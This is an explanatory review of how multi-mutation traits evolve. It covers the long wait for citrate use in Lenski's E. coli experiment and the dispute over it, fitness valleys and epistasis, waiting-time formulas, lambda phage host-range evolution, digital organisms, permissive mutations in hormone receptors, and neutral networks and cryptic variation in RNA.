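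| Strains | Effect of the first step on fitness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early strains | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| About generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| From generation 29,000 | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

Leon and colleagues suspect that adaptation to glucose caused the harmful period. Around the time that period began, the lineage acquired a mutation in *nadR*, a gene that regulates a molecule central to metabolism. After that, the exchange of succinate for citrate may have upset the cell's chemistry. In two of the worst affected strains, the first step made cells much slower to start growing after a transfer. Later mutations, including the one in citrate synthase, probably removed the problem. All twelve populations have mutations in *nadR*, so some of the others may have entered the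 same harmful period and never left it.

If the first step was useful at the start, clonal interference could explain why it did not spread then. These bacteria reproduce without sex, so useful mutations that arise in different cells cannot come together in one descendant. The lineages that carry them compete instead, and the one with the larger advantage usually drives out the others.

A rough calculation shows how strongly competition between mutants works against a weak mutation. Each population has about five million cells just after a transfer. If a single mutant grows faster than the rest by a fraction s, its descendants need about ln(5,000,000)/(s ln 2) generations to make up half the population. This takes about 2,200 generations with a 1% advantage and about 220 with a 10% advantage. A 1% mutant therefore stays rare for a long time, and a 10% mutant that arises elsewhere in the flask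 can easily overtake it. The weaker mutant's lineage has the best chance of lasting if one of its few members gains a better mutation.

Early in the experiment, many mutations were more beneficial than the first step toward using citrate. Some improved growth on glucose by changing a single DNA letter or disabling a gene, which happens more often than the particular rearrangements that activate *citT*. Leon and colleagues compared the first step's benefit with the estimated advantage of successful mutations at each point in the experiment. Even by generation 5,000, the first step was average at best. As the population adapted, the best remaining improvements became smaller. By generation 29,000, the first step was among the most beneficial mutations available, and citrate users appeared within the next 2,500 generations.

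Leon and colleagues also considered whether other bacteria in the flask had made the first step beneficial, for example by releasing useful waste. They repeated the test with the competing strains making up 1% of a mixture and bacteria from generation 31,000 making up the rest. The advantage was only 0.9%, which doesn't support this idea. Adaptation to acetate seems to have mattered through its effects on the cells' own metabolism instead.

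### The dispute over whether history mattered

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the long wait was an artefact of the experiment. They gave *E. coli* citrate with little or no other food, and in most tests they moved the bacteria to fresh liquid once a week instead of once a day. They obtained 46 independent citrate users, the fastest after about 12 generations, and refined versions within 100. They also grew 16 flasks of K-12, a common laboratory strain, either with glucose and citrate at the same concentrations as in Lenski's flasks or with a little glycerol in place of the glucose. Within nine weeks, 15 of the 16 had produced citrate users.

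Lenski's own ancestral strain also evolved weak citrate use, in 6 of 12 flasks. This is strong evidence that weak citrate use did not need 30,000 generations of preparation. Van Hofwegen and colleagues did not keep these flasks going until refined citrate users appeared, because the strain has a defect, absent in K-12, that they expected to slow the process. It lacks a working *dcuS* gene, which normally switches on *dctA* when succinate is present, so it cannot recover the succinate it loses while taking in citrate.

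In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) attribute the delay mainly to this defect and to the daily transfers. Cells with extra copies of *citT* have an advantage only after the glucose runs out, and each transfer to fresh glucose selects against them again. They argue that all twelve populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly if Lenski had started with K-12. They also estimate that about one cell in 10⁵ activates *citT* and about one in 10⁹ acquires the required *dctA* mutation. Multiplying these gives about one cell in 10¹⁴ with both changes, and by their count the experiment had produced close to 10¹⁴ cells by then.

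That calculation assumes the two changes had to arise in one cell with no help from selection. But the first citrate users had an active *citT* gene before the *dctA* mutation arose, and their small advantage helped them survive in the meantime. The defect also cannot explain why later clones, especially those from one branch, produced citrate users more often in the replays, because all twelve populations started with it. It is still a good explanation for why full citrate use was harder to reach from this strain than from K-12.

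Lenski and his colleagues argue that the faster experiments removed the obstacles that caused the delay. Blount and Lenski published a critique on Lenski's blog (reported in Sandwalk, 2016), and Leon and colleagues later developed the argument. When citrate is almost the only food left for days, even a very weak ability to use it is a large advantage. A slow start after a transfer matters little if rivals cannot grow at all, and mutations that improve growth on glucose compete much less. Under those conditions, the first step would help almost any strain. The fast results therefore don't show that earlier mutations were irrelevant when transfers came every day.

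Both sides can be right about what they tested. The *citT* and *dctA* changes are enough for citrate use, as Quandt and colleagues also found. Whether a lineage with only the first change survives long enough to gain the second depends on its other genes, competing lineages and how often the researchers transfer it. Van Hofwegen and colleagues predict that Lenski's strain would have evolved citrate use sooner, and in more than one population, if its *dcuS* gene had worked. Repairing the gene and repeating the experiment with daily transfers would test this prediction.

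Van Hofwegen and colleagues also objected that the bacteria had gained no gene with a new function and had not become a new species, but a key innovation in the ecological sense requires neither. In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, Taylor calls the debate over whether the results support evolutionary theory "more about semantics than science".

### Which account fits

If the measurements in the ancestor are right, the strict co-requirement account is wrong. The *dctA* mutation did nothing for citrate use without an active *citT* gene, but activating *citT* gave a slight benefit by itself, so selection could favour the two changes one after the other. Something closer to a co-requirement existed from about generation 10,000 to 20,000, when activating *citT* was harmful unless other mutations were also present. This is called a fitness valley, and a mutation that is harmful in one genetic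 background and helpful in another shows sign epistasis. The valley appeared as the population adapted and disappeared as it adapted further.

The idea that neutral mutations made citrate use more likely to evolve has less support. Later clones did evolve it more often than earlier ones, as this idea predicts, but their better adaptation to the flasks could also explain the difference. The citrate synthase mutation helped the bacteria eat acetate, so it was not neutral. Neutral mutations may still have contributed, because nobody has identified all the potentiating mutations.

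The threshold account fits the final stage best. The population suddenly grew several-fold after generation 33,000, but weak citrate users had already been present for at least 1,500 generations, and a sensitive competition test could detect their small advantage. The account explains the timing poorly. If ordinary improvement were the whole explanation, the other populations should have evolved citrate use at similar times, but none has in more than twice as many generations.

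Weak selection and competition explain much of the wait, and the harmful period added many thousands of generations. The main uncertainty is whether the 1% advantage in the ancestor was real. If the true effect was zero, the lineage began on a fitness plateau, and early citrate users would have had to survive by chance even without better-adapted rivals.

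## When several mutations must come together

In Lenski's bacteria, the first step towards eating citrate seems to have been slightly useful by itself, so the population did not have to wait for two useless changes to occur together in one cell. Other traits may have no useful first step. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a signal molecule and its receptor, which may both have to change before a new signal works. The wait for both changes depends on the population size, the mutation rate and, above all, the effect of each change without the other.

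### Measuring how mutations interact

Take two sites in a genome, each with an old variant (a or b) and a new one (A or B), and let w be fitness relative to the original genotype ab. If the mutations act independently, each multiplies fitness by its own factor, so their effects add up on a logarithmic scale. Epistasis, written ε, is the departure from that sum:

ε = ln w(AB) − [ln w(Ab) + ln w(aB)]

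A positive ε means that the double mutant is fitter than expected from the single mutants. But the course of evolution depends less on the size of ε than on whether a mutation switches between harmful and helpful when its partner is present. *Robust genetic codes enhance protein evolvability* classifies pairs of mutations by checking for such switches. The fitness values below are invented to show each kind of pair.

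| Kind of epistasis | ab | Ab | aB | AB | ε | Uphill routes from ab to AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 0 | Both |
| Magnitude | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.07 | Both |
| Sign | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 0.18 | Only through aB |
| Reciprocal sign | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 0.28 | None |

Under magnitude epistasis, each mutation always helps, but it helps more (or less) when the other is present. In the sign epistasis row, A is harmful alone but helpful once B is present, so selection can build the pair if B comes first. In the last row, each mutation is harmful without the other. Any single change from ab or AB therefore lowers fitness, so both are fitness peaks with a valley between them.

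When glucose is scarce, yeast often evolves either a mutation that cuts short the gene *mth1* or extra copies of the sugar-transport genes *HXT6/7*. *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations* reports that a strain with either change alone is fitter than the original strain, but a strain with both is less fit than the original. The two single mutants are therefore the fitness peaks, and a population that has evolved one change is unlikely to evolve the other.

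Only reciprocal sign epistasis can create separate peaks, but it does not always do so when more than two sites are involved. A population might get around the valley through a third mutation, C, that raises fitness, makes A helpful, and is then lost after B arrives. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) notes that a landscape is certain to have several peaks if it has reciprocal sign epistasis and no other sign epistasis. In general, according to *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), no local pattern of reciprocal sign epistasis guarantees more than one peak. *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign* (Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova, 2022) calculates how many reciprocal sign interactions a landscape with a given number of peaks must contain.

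A strict co-requirement does not fit this scheme well. If A and B each do nothing alone but raise fitness by 10% together, neither ever switches from harmful to helpful, and the population starts on a plateau instead of a peak. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* describes a 2026 result by Ivankov and Zorin for landscapes with neutral mutations. Such a landscape can have several peaks without sign epistasis between any two single mutations, but it must still contain a form of reciprocal sign epistasis in which a group of changes counts as one mutation.

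Neutral steps can also open routes that selection alone would leave closed. Five mutations in one gene together give *E. coli* strong resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime. If mutations can be lost and regained along the way, there are about 18 billion routes from the original gene to the resistant one, and resistance rises at every step on only 27 of them. *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability* (Roy, 2009) found that allowing steps that leave resistance unchanged makes more routes accessible.

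### How long a population waits

A population can cross a valley or plateau in two ways. In sequential fixation, chance spreads the first mutation to the whole population, and the second arises later. In stochastic tunnelling, the first mutation stays rare, and one of its few carriers gains the second before the lineage dies out.

Weissman and colleagues calculate the rate of tunnelling in an asexual population of N individuals. The first mutation arises at rate μ₀ per individual per generation, and its carriers gain the second at rate μ₁. The double mutant has an advantage s. Even a beneficial mutant's lineage usually dies out by chance while it is rare, and in their model the double mutant's lineage survives with probability about s. Each carrier of the first mutation therefore has a chance of about μ₁s per generation of producing a double mutant whose descendants take over.

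Most neutral lineages vanish within a few generations. A lineage lasts T generations with a probability of about 1/T, and if it does, it has grown to about T members. That gives roughly T × T chances for the second mutation. Success becomes likely once T²μ₁s reaches 1, which means that the lineage must last about 1/√(μ₁s) generations. The probability of lasting that long is √(μ₁s). Since Nμ₀ new lineages start in each generation, the expected wait is

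τ ≈ 1 / (Nμ₀√(μ₁s)).

If the first mutation lowers fitness by δ, selection stops its lineage from growing much beyond 1/δ members. When δ is much larger than 2√(μ₁s), the wait becomes

τ ≈ δ / (Nμ₀μ₁s).

Suppose the population has 30 million members, each mutation arises at a rate of 10⁻⁹, and the advantage is 0.1. The last column converts generations into time using the generation time in Lenski's flasks.

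| Route | Expected wait in generations | Time at 6.6 generations a day |
|---|---|---|
| A single step that helps by itself | 330 | 50 days |
| Two mutations, first one neutral | 3.3 million | 1,400 years |
| Two mutations, first one costs 1% | 3.3 billion | 1.4 million years |
| Both mutations in the same cell in the same generation | 330 billion | 140 million years |

*The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2015) uses a model with less random variation in how many offspring each individual leaves. A beneficial mutant then survives with a probability of about 2s, and the first three waits are half as long, so the ratios between them stay the same.

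If the first mutation is neutral, the pair takes 10,000 times as long as one helpful mutation. If the first mutation lowers fitness by 1%, the wait is another 1,000 times as long. In this example, a reduction in fitness has little effect on the wait only if it is well below 0.002%, which is far too small for a competition experiment to detect. A biologist who finds no reduction in the laboratory may therefore still misjudge the wait by a large factor.

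The wait also depends on how many mutations can complete the pair. If any of 100 different second mutations would do, the expected time falls by a factor of 100 when the first mutation is harmful, but only by a factor of 10 when it is neutral. A neutral lineage acquires the second mutation mainly by lasting an unusually long time. Having more possible second mutations shortens the time it must last but doesn't make long survival more common. The replays showed that many different second mutations could complete the pair for citrate use.

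Requiring a third mutation raises the wait to about 330 million generations if both intermediates are neutral. If each intermediate is 1% less fit than the original, the wait is about 3 × 10¹⁶ generations, so a population this size would in practice never acquire all three mutations. Learning theorists use a related count for neural networks, called the leap, which is the largest number of new input variables a learner must discover at once.

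### Small populations and easier alternatives

Larger populations don't always cross fitness valleys faster, even though they produce more mutants. If the mutation rate is the same and the first mutation lowers fitness by 1%, the formulas of Weissman and colleagues give crossing times of about 2 billion generations for a population of 100, 2 trillion for a population of 1,000 and 3.3 billion for one of 30 million. In the smallest population, drift can spread a slightly harmful mutation to every member. In the population of 1,000, selection nearly always removes the mutation before it spreads that far, and double mutants are still too rare to make up for this.

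Wright proposed that small, partly isolated groups help a species reach higher fitness peaks. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Bitbol and Schwab, 2014) models equal groups that exchange members at random. In the model, splitting a population helps it cross a fitness valley substantially faster only if the groups are small enough for drift to fix the first mutation. Migration must also be rare enough for the groups to evolve independently, but common enough for the first success to spread. Under the best conditions, ten groups of 100 could cross the valley in a few hundred million generations, compared with 2 trillion for a single group of 1,000. The model gives some support to Wright's idea, but evolution experiments with divided populations have had mixed results.

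Inherited differences other than mutations can have a similar effect. Genetically identical cells often divide at different speeds, and daughter cells can inherit those differences for several generations. Van Egeren, Madsen and Michor (2018), in *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism*, simulated a population of 100 cells that had to pass through a stage that lowered their fitness by 5%. The population got through this stage faster when the differences lasted long enough, because a harmful mutation sometimes arose in an unusually fit cell and spread with its descendants. This may matter in cancer, where losing one copy of a protective gene can slow a cell's division until it loses the other copy.

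All these calculations assume that no easier improvement is available, but populations usually have one. Ochs and Desai therefore modeled populations with two mutually exclusive routes. One mutation helps immediately, while another leads through a valley or plateau to a larger benefit. Medium-sized populations were the most likely to take the immediate gain. Drift sometimes fixed the intermediate first in small populations. In very large ones, double mutants could arise while the immediately helpful mutation was still spreading.

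The population needed to favor the harder route can be larger than most real populations. Suppose the easy mutation raises fitness by 1%, the pair raises it by 10%, the first mutation of the pair has no effect on its own, and every mutation rate is 10⁻⁹. By Ochs and Desai's formula, a population would need about 2.7 trillion members to take the harder route half the time. The required size is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the mutation rate, so viruses, which mutate faster than animals, can reach it far more easily.

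Weissman and colleagues suggest that harder routes may be more common than this implies, because there are many more possible pairs of mutations than single mutations, especially for a well-adapted population that has used up most of its easy improvements. With the numbers above, a neutral first mutation is about 10,000 times less likely to lead to success than one that gives an immediate 10% advantage. Useful pairs could arise as often as useful single mutations if 10,000 times as many first steps led to them. Nobody knows whether real genomes contain that many such first steps.

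### A virus that needed four mutations

The virus lambda infects *E. coli* by attaching to a protein called LamB on the cell's surface. *Host coevolution alters the adaptive landscape of a virus* (Burmeister, Lenski and Meyer, 2016) describes an experiment in which Justin Meyer and colleagues grew the virus and the bacterium together in 96 flasks for 20 days, with daily transfers like Lenski's. In 24 of the flasks, the virus evolved to enter through a different surface protein, OmpF, after an average of 12 days.

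To use OmpF, the virus needed four mutations in the gene for its attachment protein. Viruses with only three of the four could not use OmpF at all. The mutations came together too often for them to have arisen simultaneously by chance. Gupta, Zaman and colleagues (2022), in *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes*, describe the requirement as three specific mutations and one further change. They estimate about 6 billion viruses per flask over 960 generations, with a mutation rate of 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ per DNA letter. At those values, the chance that even the three specific mutations would arise together in one replication is about 3 in a billion per flask.

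The mutations accumulated because they helped the virus attach to LamB, the receptor it already used. Burmeister and colleagues took viruses from six flasks four days before the ability to use OmpF appeared. None could use OmpF, but all six attached to the original bacteria much faster than the ancestral virus did. A test of OmpF use would have shown no progress until the last mutation arrived, but a test of attachment to LamB would have shown progress days earlier.

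The bacteria also evolved resistance to the virus. By the eighth day, mutants that made much less LamB had nearly taken over in every flask. This resistance strengthened selection for four of the six intermediate viruses, but one of the others did better on the original bacteria, and resistance made no difference to the last. It was therefore unclear whether resistance had helped the virus evolve to use OmpF or had just happened at the same time.

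Gupta and colleagues answered this by building hundreds of viruses with different combinations of ten mutations. They measured the fitness of 580 of them on the original host and 131 on a resistant one. They then used these values to simulate evolution, estimating missing ones from similar viruses. In the simulations, the virus was more likely to evolve OmpF use when the host switched from the original to the resistant one partway through. This held for all nine switching times they tried, although two of the differences were not statistically significant. In one flask from the earlier experiment, the first mutation on the path to OmpF was favoured only on the original host, and the next only on the resistant one.

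Gupta and colleagues then repeated the evolution. When they started with the ancestral virus, 3 of 12 populations evolved OmpF use with the original host, and none of 12 did with a host that was resistant from the start. These two groups alone are weak evidence, since all three successes would land in the first group by chance about 11% of the time. But if the earlier success rate of one in four applied, 12 failures in a row would have a probability of only about 3%. When the resistant host was given viruses already one or two mutations away from using OmpF, 16 of 24 populations succeeded, so resistance blocked the early steps toward using OmpF but not the last ones.

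Strobel, Horwitz and Meyer (2022), in *Viral protein instability enhances host-range evolvability*, measured how much longer a virus takes to evolve an ability when it needs one more mutation. They removed a critical mutation from a virus that could use OmpF, and all six populations of the resulting virus regained the ability within one or two days. They also tested two versions whose attachment protein was more stable when heated. These versions needed two mutations. Most of their populations still couldn't use OmpF when the experiment ended on day ten, and the rest took six to ten days.

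### Rewarding the parts of a complex function

Self-copying computer programs allow a more direct test of useful intermediates, because the researcher decides what to reward. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete for processor time. A program received extra time if it performed any of nine logical operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, EQU, compares two binary numbers digit by digit and marks where they match.

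The logic operation EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations of computer programs when Lenski and colleagues also rewarded simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU. The first programs to perform EQU differed from their parents by one or two mutations, so the ability appeared suddenly, but it depended on many earlier mutations that had built simpler operations. No particular simpler operation was essential.

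Some of the necessary steps were harmful. In one population the researchers traced in detail, a mutation sharply reduced fitness just before EQU appeared. When they reversed that mutation in the program that could perform EQU, the program lost the ability. Selection had therefore brought the population close to EQU, but it took luck for the harmful mutation to persist until the next one arrived.

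The experiment is strong evidence that rewards for simpler operations can make it possible for a complex one to evolve. It cannot show how often such rewards occur in nature, because the researchers chose operations in which the simpler ones can serve as parts of the harder ones.

### Mutations that had to come first

Proteins provide cases in which the necessary early changes had no obvious use. The biologist Joseph Thornton and his colleagues infer the sequences of extinct proteins from the proteins of living animals, then make the extinct proteins and test them. In *Crystal structure of an ancient protein* (2007), Ortlund, Bridgham and colleagues studied the ancestor of the receptor that lets human cells respond to the stress hormone cortisol. The ancestral receptor, more than 400 million years old, also responded to other hormones, including aldosterone, but its descendant became specific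 to cortisol.

Two mutations shifted the preference towards cortisol, and three more completed the change. When the researchers added those three without two other mutations from the same period, the receptor stopped working. These two permissive mutations had little effect on the receptor's function by themselves, but they stabilised parts of the protein that the later changes would otherwise have disrupted.

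Permissive mutations can be hard to replace. In *Historical contingency and its intrinsic basis in glucocorticoid receptor evolution* (2014), Harms and Thornton screened thousands of variants of the ancestral receptor for other mutations that would have let it tolerate the switch, and found none. If the permissive mutations were neutral in the ancient animals, they must have spread by chance before the later changes could persist. But they might have had some benefit that a test of hormone response in cultured cells would not detect.

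But stability doesn't always make a protein more able to change. It let the receptor tolerate the mutations that changed its function, but in lambda it usually meant that one more mutation was needed. Strobel and colleagues suggest that a less stable attachment protein can take more than one shape, including shapes that fit OmpF. Whether a silent change helps or hinders the evolution of an ability therefore depends on the ability.

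### Luck, useful intermediates and changed surroundings

No survey shows how often populations get mutations that are needed together by luck. In lambda and the digital organisms, the needed changes built up mostly through intermediates that were themselves useful, and the same seems to be true of citrate. Among these cases, the hormone receptor is the one most likely to have depended on luck. None of the experiments shows chance alone bringing together three or more changes that were all useless until the set was complete, and the calculated waiting times suggest that this should be very rare outside huge or fast-mutating populations.

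Luck is more plausible when only two mutations must come together. Weissman and colleagues cite evidence that the influenza virus often acquires such pairs in the protein it uses to attach to cells. Pairs may also be fairly common in the DNA of mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of animal cells, because it mutates quickly. In *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?*, Nelson and Grishin (2019) simulated genes for very small proteins under conditions like those in human mitochondria. Over about six million years, roughly 3% of gene copies crossed a fitness valley about 0.6% deep, and the researchers extrapolated to about 10% for genes twice as long. But in the deepest crossings, the second mutation mostly restored a building block similar to the original at the same site. Such a crossing repairs damage and need not produce anything new, so the 10% figure doesn't estimate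 how often crossing a valley leads to a new ability.

A change of surroundings can remove the need for luck by making the first mutation useful for a while. In *Identification of the potentiating mutations and synergistic epistasis that enabled the evolution*, Douglas, Chubiz and colleagues (2017) grew *Salmonella* with a strain of *E. coli* that needed methionine but could not make it. The *E. coli* could eat the sugar provided and released waste that fed the *Salmonella*, so both would grow if the *Salmonella* released methionine in return. To do this well, the *Salmonella* needed both a mutation that removed a brake on methionine production and another that altered an enzyme, since neither was enough alone.

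Six attempts to select for cooperation directly, each lasting three to five days, failed. A seventh lasted eight weeks and produced one cooperator, which grew very slowly and had evolved by a different route, through a single mutation. The researchers had more success when they first exposed *Salmonella* to ethionine, a poison that resembles methionine. Resistance came from mutations that removed the brake. When they grew the resistant strains with *E. coli*, eight cooperators evolved, all with the required second mutation.

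The poison worked so well partly because Douglas and colleagues knew in advance that resistance to it often raises methionine production. They also picked out the resistant colonies at once, so these never had to compete with faster-growing cells. In nature, the right conditions would have to come in the right order by chance, and the first mutation would have to survive until the conditions changed. In lambda, the order depended less on chance, because each improvement in the virus increased the pressure on the bacteria to become resistant, and their resistance then favoured the next mutations towards using OmpF.

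## Silent genetic variation as preparation for new traits

The two permissive mutations in the ancestral hormone receptor did little when they arose, but the receptor's later switch to cortisol depended on them. If such mutations are common, a population whose traits are not changing may still be moving closer to a new trait. Biologists have tested this idea most closely in single molecules, where they can read every genetic change and measure its effect.

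### What makes a mutation neutral

A mutation is neutral if it has no effect on fitness in the present environment, so it can be neutral in one environment but not another. Wagner (2005), in *Robustness, evolvability, and neutrality*, gives the example of a mutation that changes how well a bacterium extracts energy from gluconate, a relative of glucose. The mutation may make no difference while other sugars are plentiful, but it can matter a great deal when gluconate is the only food. Wagner argues that almost any mutation would have an effect in some environment or alongside some other mutation. He thinks biologists should call a mutation neutral only with respect to a particular function, environment and genetic background.

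*Epistasis Increases the Rate of Conditionally Neutral Substitution in an Adapting Population* (Draghi, Parsons and Plotkin, 2011) starts from the geneticist Motoo Kimura's observation that neutral mutations should replace older variants at the same rate as they arise in each individual, whatever the population size. If each of N asexual individuals gains a neutral mutation with probability μ per generation, then on average Nμ new ones appear each generation. Each has a 1/N chance of spreading to the whole population, so the rate of replacement is Nμ × 1/N = μ. With μ = 0.001, one neutral mutation takes over about every 1,000 generations.

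A nearly neutral mutation affects fitness too weakly for selection to overcome drift. This happens when the effect is smaller than roughly 1/N, where N is the population size. A mutation that reduces fitness by 0.01% is nearly neutral in a population of 1,000, but selection will usually remove it from a population of a million. Cryptic variation has no visible effect until the environment or another gene changes.

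Co-option is different because the thing that gains a new use was already useful. In some animals, one of the proteins that bend light in the lens of the eye is lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that helps cells process sugar. Mutations in DNA near its gene made lens cells produce far more of the enzyme, which kept its job elsewhere in the body. Several genes that divide a fly embryo into segments also help form the eyespots on butterfly wings, where they interact differently.

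Biologists have long disputed how much natural variation is neutral. Wagner judged in 2005 that three decades of data favoured the view that selection affects much of it. Even a mutation that leaves a gene's protein unchanged can slow the protein's production. But a mutation can still prepare the way for a new trait if it persists until the next change arrives, even if it does not stay neutral forever.

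### Many sequences, one shape

RNA is the simplest example of how neutral mutations could do this. It is a chain of four kinds of building block, labelled A, C, G and U. Because A pairs with U and G with C, the chain folds back on itself into paired stretches and loops. In *Chance and Necessity in Evolution*, Schuster and Fontana treat the sequence as the genotype and the pattern of pairs, or shape, as the phenotype. A computer can predict the shape from the sequence, so researchers can examine millions of mutants.

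There are far more sequences than shapes, because each extra letter multiplies the number of possible sequences by 4 but the number of shapes by only about 1.8. Schuster, Fontana and colleagues found in *From Sequences to Shapes and Back* that sequences are also spread very unevenly across shapes, so a few shapes are common and many are rare. In *Robustness and evolvability*, Wagner (2008) folded a million random 30-letter sequences. The most common shape appeared about 1,700 times, and many shapes appeared once. Even a shape that appears once in a million sequences is formed by about a trillion of all possible 30-letter sequences.

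Sequences that share a common shape usually form a genotype network (also called a neutral network). A population spreads through this network as neutral mutations accumulate, and the new shapes one mutation away differ across the network. Wagner compared 100 sequences for each of 25,000 shapes and listed the new shapes one mutation away from each sequence. For a typical shape, about 60% of the entries in the combined list were distinct. If all 100 sequences had the same new shapes one mutation away, the figure would have been about 1%.

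Suppose every sequence borders on five new shapes, and each of ten neutral steps replaces two of them.

| Neutral steps taken | New shapes one mutation away | Different shapes within reach so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D, E | 5 |
| 1 | C, D, E, F, G | 7 |
| 2 | E, F, G, H, I | 9 |
| 7 | O, P, Q, R, S | 19 |
| 10 | U, V, W, X, Y | 25 |

The molecule keeps its old shape throughout, so a test of its function would show no change. If S is the useful shape, a lineage on this path needs eight mutations to reach it from the start but only one after the seventh step. Over the ten steps, 25 shapes come within one mutation of the lineage, but never more than five at once. A population spread along the whole path has all 25 within one mutation. The preparation can also be lost, because after the tenth step S is no longer one mutation away.

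Schuster and Fontana argue that neutral networks make evolution proceed in jumps. The sequences change steadily while the shape stays the same, until a mutation takes a sequence off the network and the shape changes all at once. In simulations of RNA populations evolving towards a target shape, fitness stays flat for long periods and then rises abruptly. But some of these rises come from several small, easily reached changes of shape in quick succession, so a jump alone is weak evidence of silent preparation.

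Laboratory work shows that neutral networks can bring very different molecules close together in sequence. *Genotype network intersections promote evolutionary innovation* describes two ribozymes, RNA molecules that act as enzymes. One cuts itself and the other joins RNA strands, and they fold into very different structures. The standard versions are 67 mutations apart, but the researchers found a version of each that kept roughly normal activity, and these two were only 14 mutations apart.

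### Whether robustness helps or hinders

A robust sequence keeps its shape after most mutations. This seems to reduce its evolvability, its capacity to produce new heritable traits, because selection cannot act on mutations that have no effect. But neutral networks could not exist without some robustness. Wagner resolved this conflict by distinguishing the robustness of a sequence from the robustness of a shape, which is the average robustness of all the sequences that fold into it.

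Among 75,000 sequences, the more robust ones bordered on fewer new shapes (a rank correlation of −0.64). Among 25,000 shapes, the more robust ones gave access to more new shapes (+0.55). Robust shapes tend to be common and have enormous networks. As a network grows, the number of new shapes around any one sequence falls a little, but the number around the whole network rises far more.

The second correlation is partly built into the method. Wagner estimated a shape's access to new shapes by multiplying a count from 100 sequences by how common the shape was, and common shapes are more robust. His simulations are more direct evidence. He started populations of 500 identical sequences on a large network and on a small one, mutated every sequence once per generation and replaced any that lost the shape. After ten generations, the populations on the large network bordered an average of 2,118 new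 shapes, compared with 874 for those on the small network. Across 4,000 starting shapes, the relation was in the same direction but modest (+0.27).

Robustness did not help find one particular distant shape. Wagner ran random searches between pairs of shapes, and the robustness of the starting sequence had almost no relation to the length of the search. A typical search passed through 63 other shapes, so the starting point soon stopped mattering.

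Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010), in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, worked out when robustness speeds up adaptation. In their model, a mutation is neutral with probability q. Otherwise it produces one of the K phenotypes that the genotype can reach, out of P possible phenotypes. The environment then changes so that one of the P phenotypes becomes the fittest. To adapt, the population must first contain an individual one mutation away from this phenotype, and that mutation must then occur.

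Robustness helps with the first requirement and hinders the second. New genotypes that border on the best phenotype arise at a rate proportional to qK/P, because a genotype must survive its mutation and then has a K/P chance of bordering on that phenotype. Each individual with such a genotype produces the best phenotype at a rate proportional to (1 − q)/K. If K equals P, every individual already borders on every phenotype, so robustness only slows adaptation. If K is smaller than P, adaptation is fastest at an intermediate q.

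Suppose each genotype can reach 5 of 100 phenotypes. A population with one genotype has a 5% chance of being able to reach the best phenotype, while one with 20 independent genotypes has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). Very large or fast-mutating populations gain less from robustness, probably because they already have enough variety.

Real RNA seems to meet the main condition. Draghi and colleagues estimated that a sequence of 40 letters could reach about 19 of more than 60,000 shapes with one mutation, and that a neutral mutation replaced about 30% of those 19. Their simulated RNA populations also adapted fastest at intermediate robustness. But the rule may not extend to every biological system. Genotype networks can also describe a cell's whole set of chemical reactions. *Genotype networks, innovation, and robustness in sulfur metabolism* found that access to new traits did not rise steadily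 with robustness in such a network.

Experiments on the virus φ6 give some support. In *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus*, populations founded by robust clones evolved greater heat resistance than those founded by less robust clones. But *Evolvability and robustness in populations of RNA virus Φ6* points out that descendants of a single clone may not have time to explore a neutral network in a short experiment. Draghi and colleagues add that comparing high and low robustness cannot reveal a benefit that rises and then falls as robustness increases.

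### Testing stored variation directly

If the silent-change account is right, restarts from late states should reach a new ability sooner. Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011), in *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, tested this with a ribozyme that cuts other RNA molecules. In each of ten generations, they introduced about one random mutation per molecule and kept only the molecules that could still cut. They ran two lines this way and added formamide, which destabilises RNA, to the second. By the end, more than 99% of the sampled molecules carried mutations, but neither line had become measurably better or worse at cutting.

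The researchers then gave each line a new target, which had a sulphur atom in the bond that the ribozyme had to cut. A control population started from the original ribozyme. All three populations began with about 10 trillion molecules and evolved under the same conditions for eight generations. In the table below, the speed of adaptation is the percentage increase in the fraction of ribozyme that reacted, divided by the number of generations.

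| Population | Speed of adaptation by generation 5 | Share with the best four-mutation set at generation 8 |
|---|---|---|
| First prepared line | 19.5 | 8.0% |
| Second prepared line (formamide) | 15.5 | 23% |
| Control | 2.5 | 0.2% |

The prepared lines adapted about eight and six times as fast as the control by generation 5, when the difference was greatest. Much of the second line's gain came from a ribozyme with four mutations, which cut the new target at 2.3 times the original rate. Hayden and colleagues found no molecule with all four before the target changed, but some in the second line had already gained two or three during the silent phase.

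One of the four mutations was harmful on its own, reducing activity on the original target by 33%. The individual effects of the other three were too small to distinguish from zero. Several combinations of the four worked about as well as the original ribozyme, which may be how the harmful one persisted.

This result is strong evidence that stored variation can speed up later adaptation, even with only two prepared lines and one control. It does not show that the silent phase saved time overall, because the prepared lines had already been mutating for ten generations. The mutation rate was also far higher than in natural populations, which would need much longer to build up as much variation.

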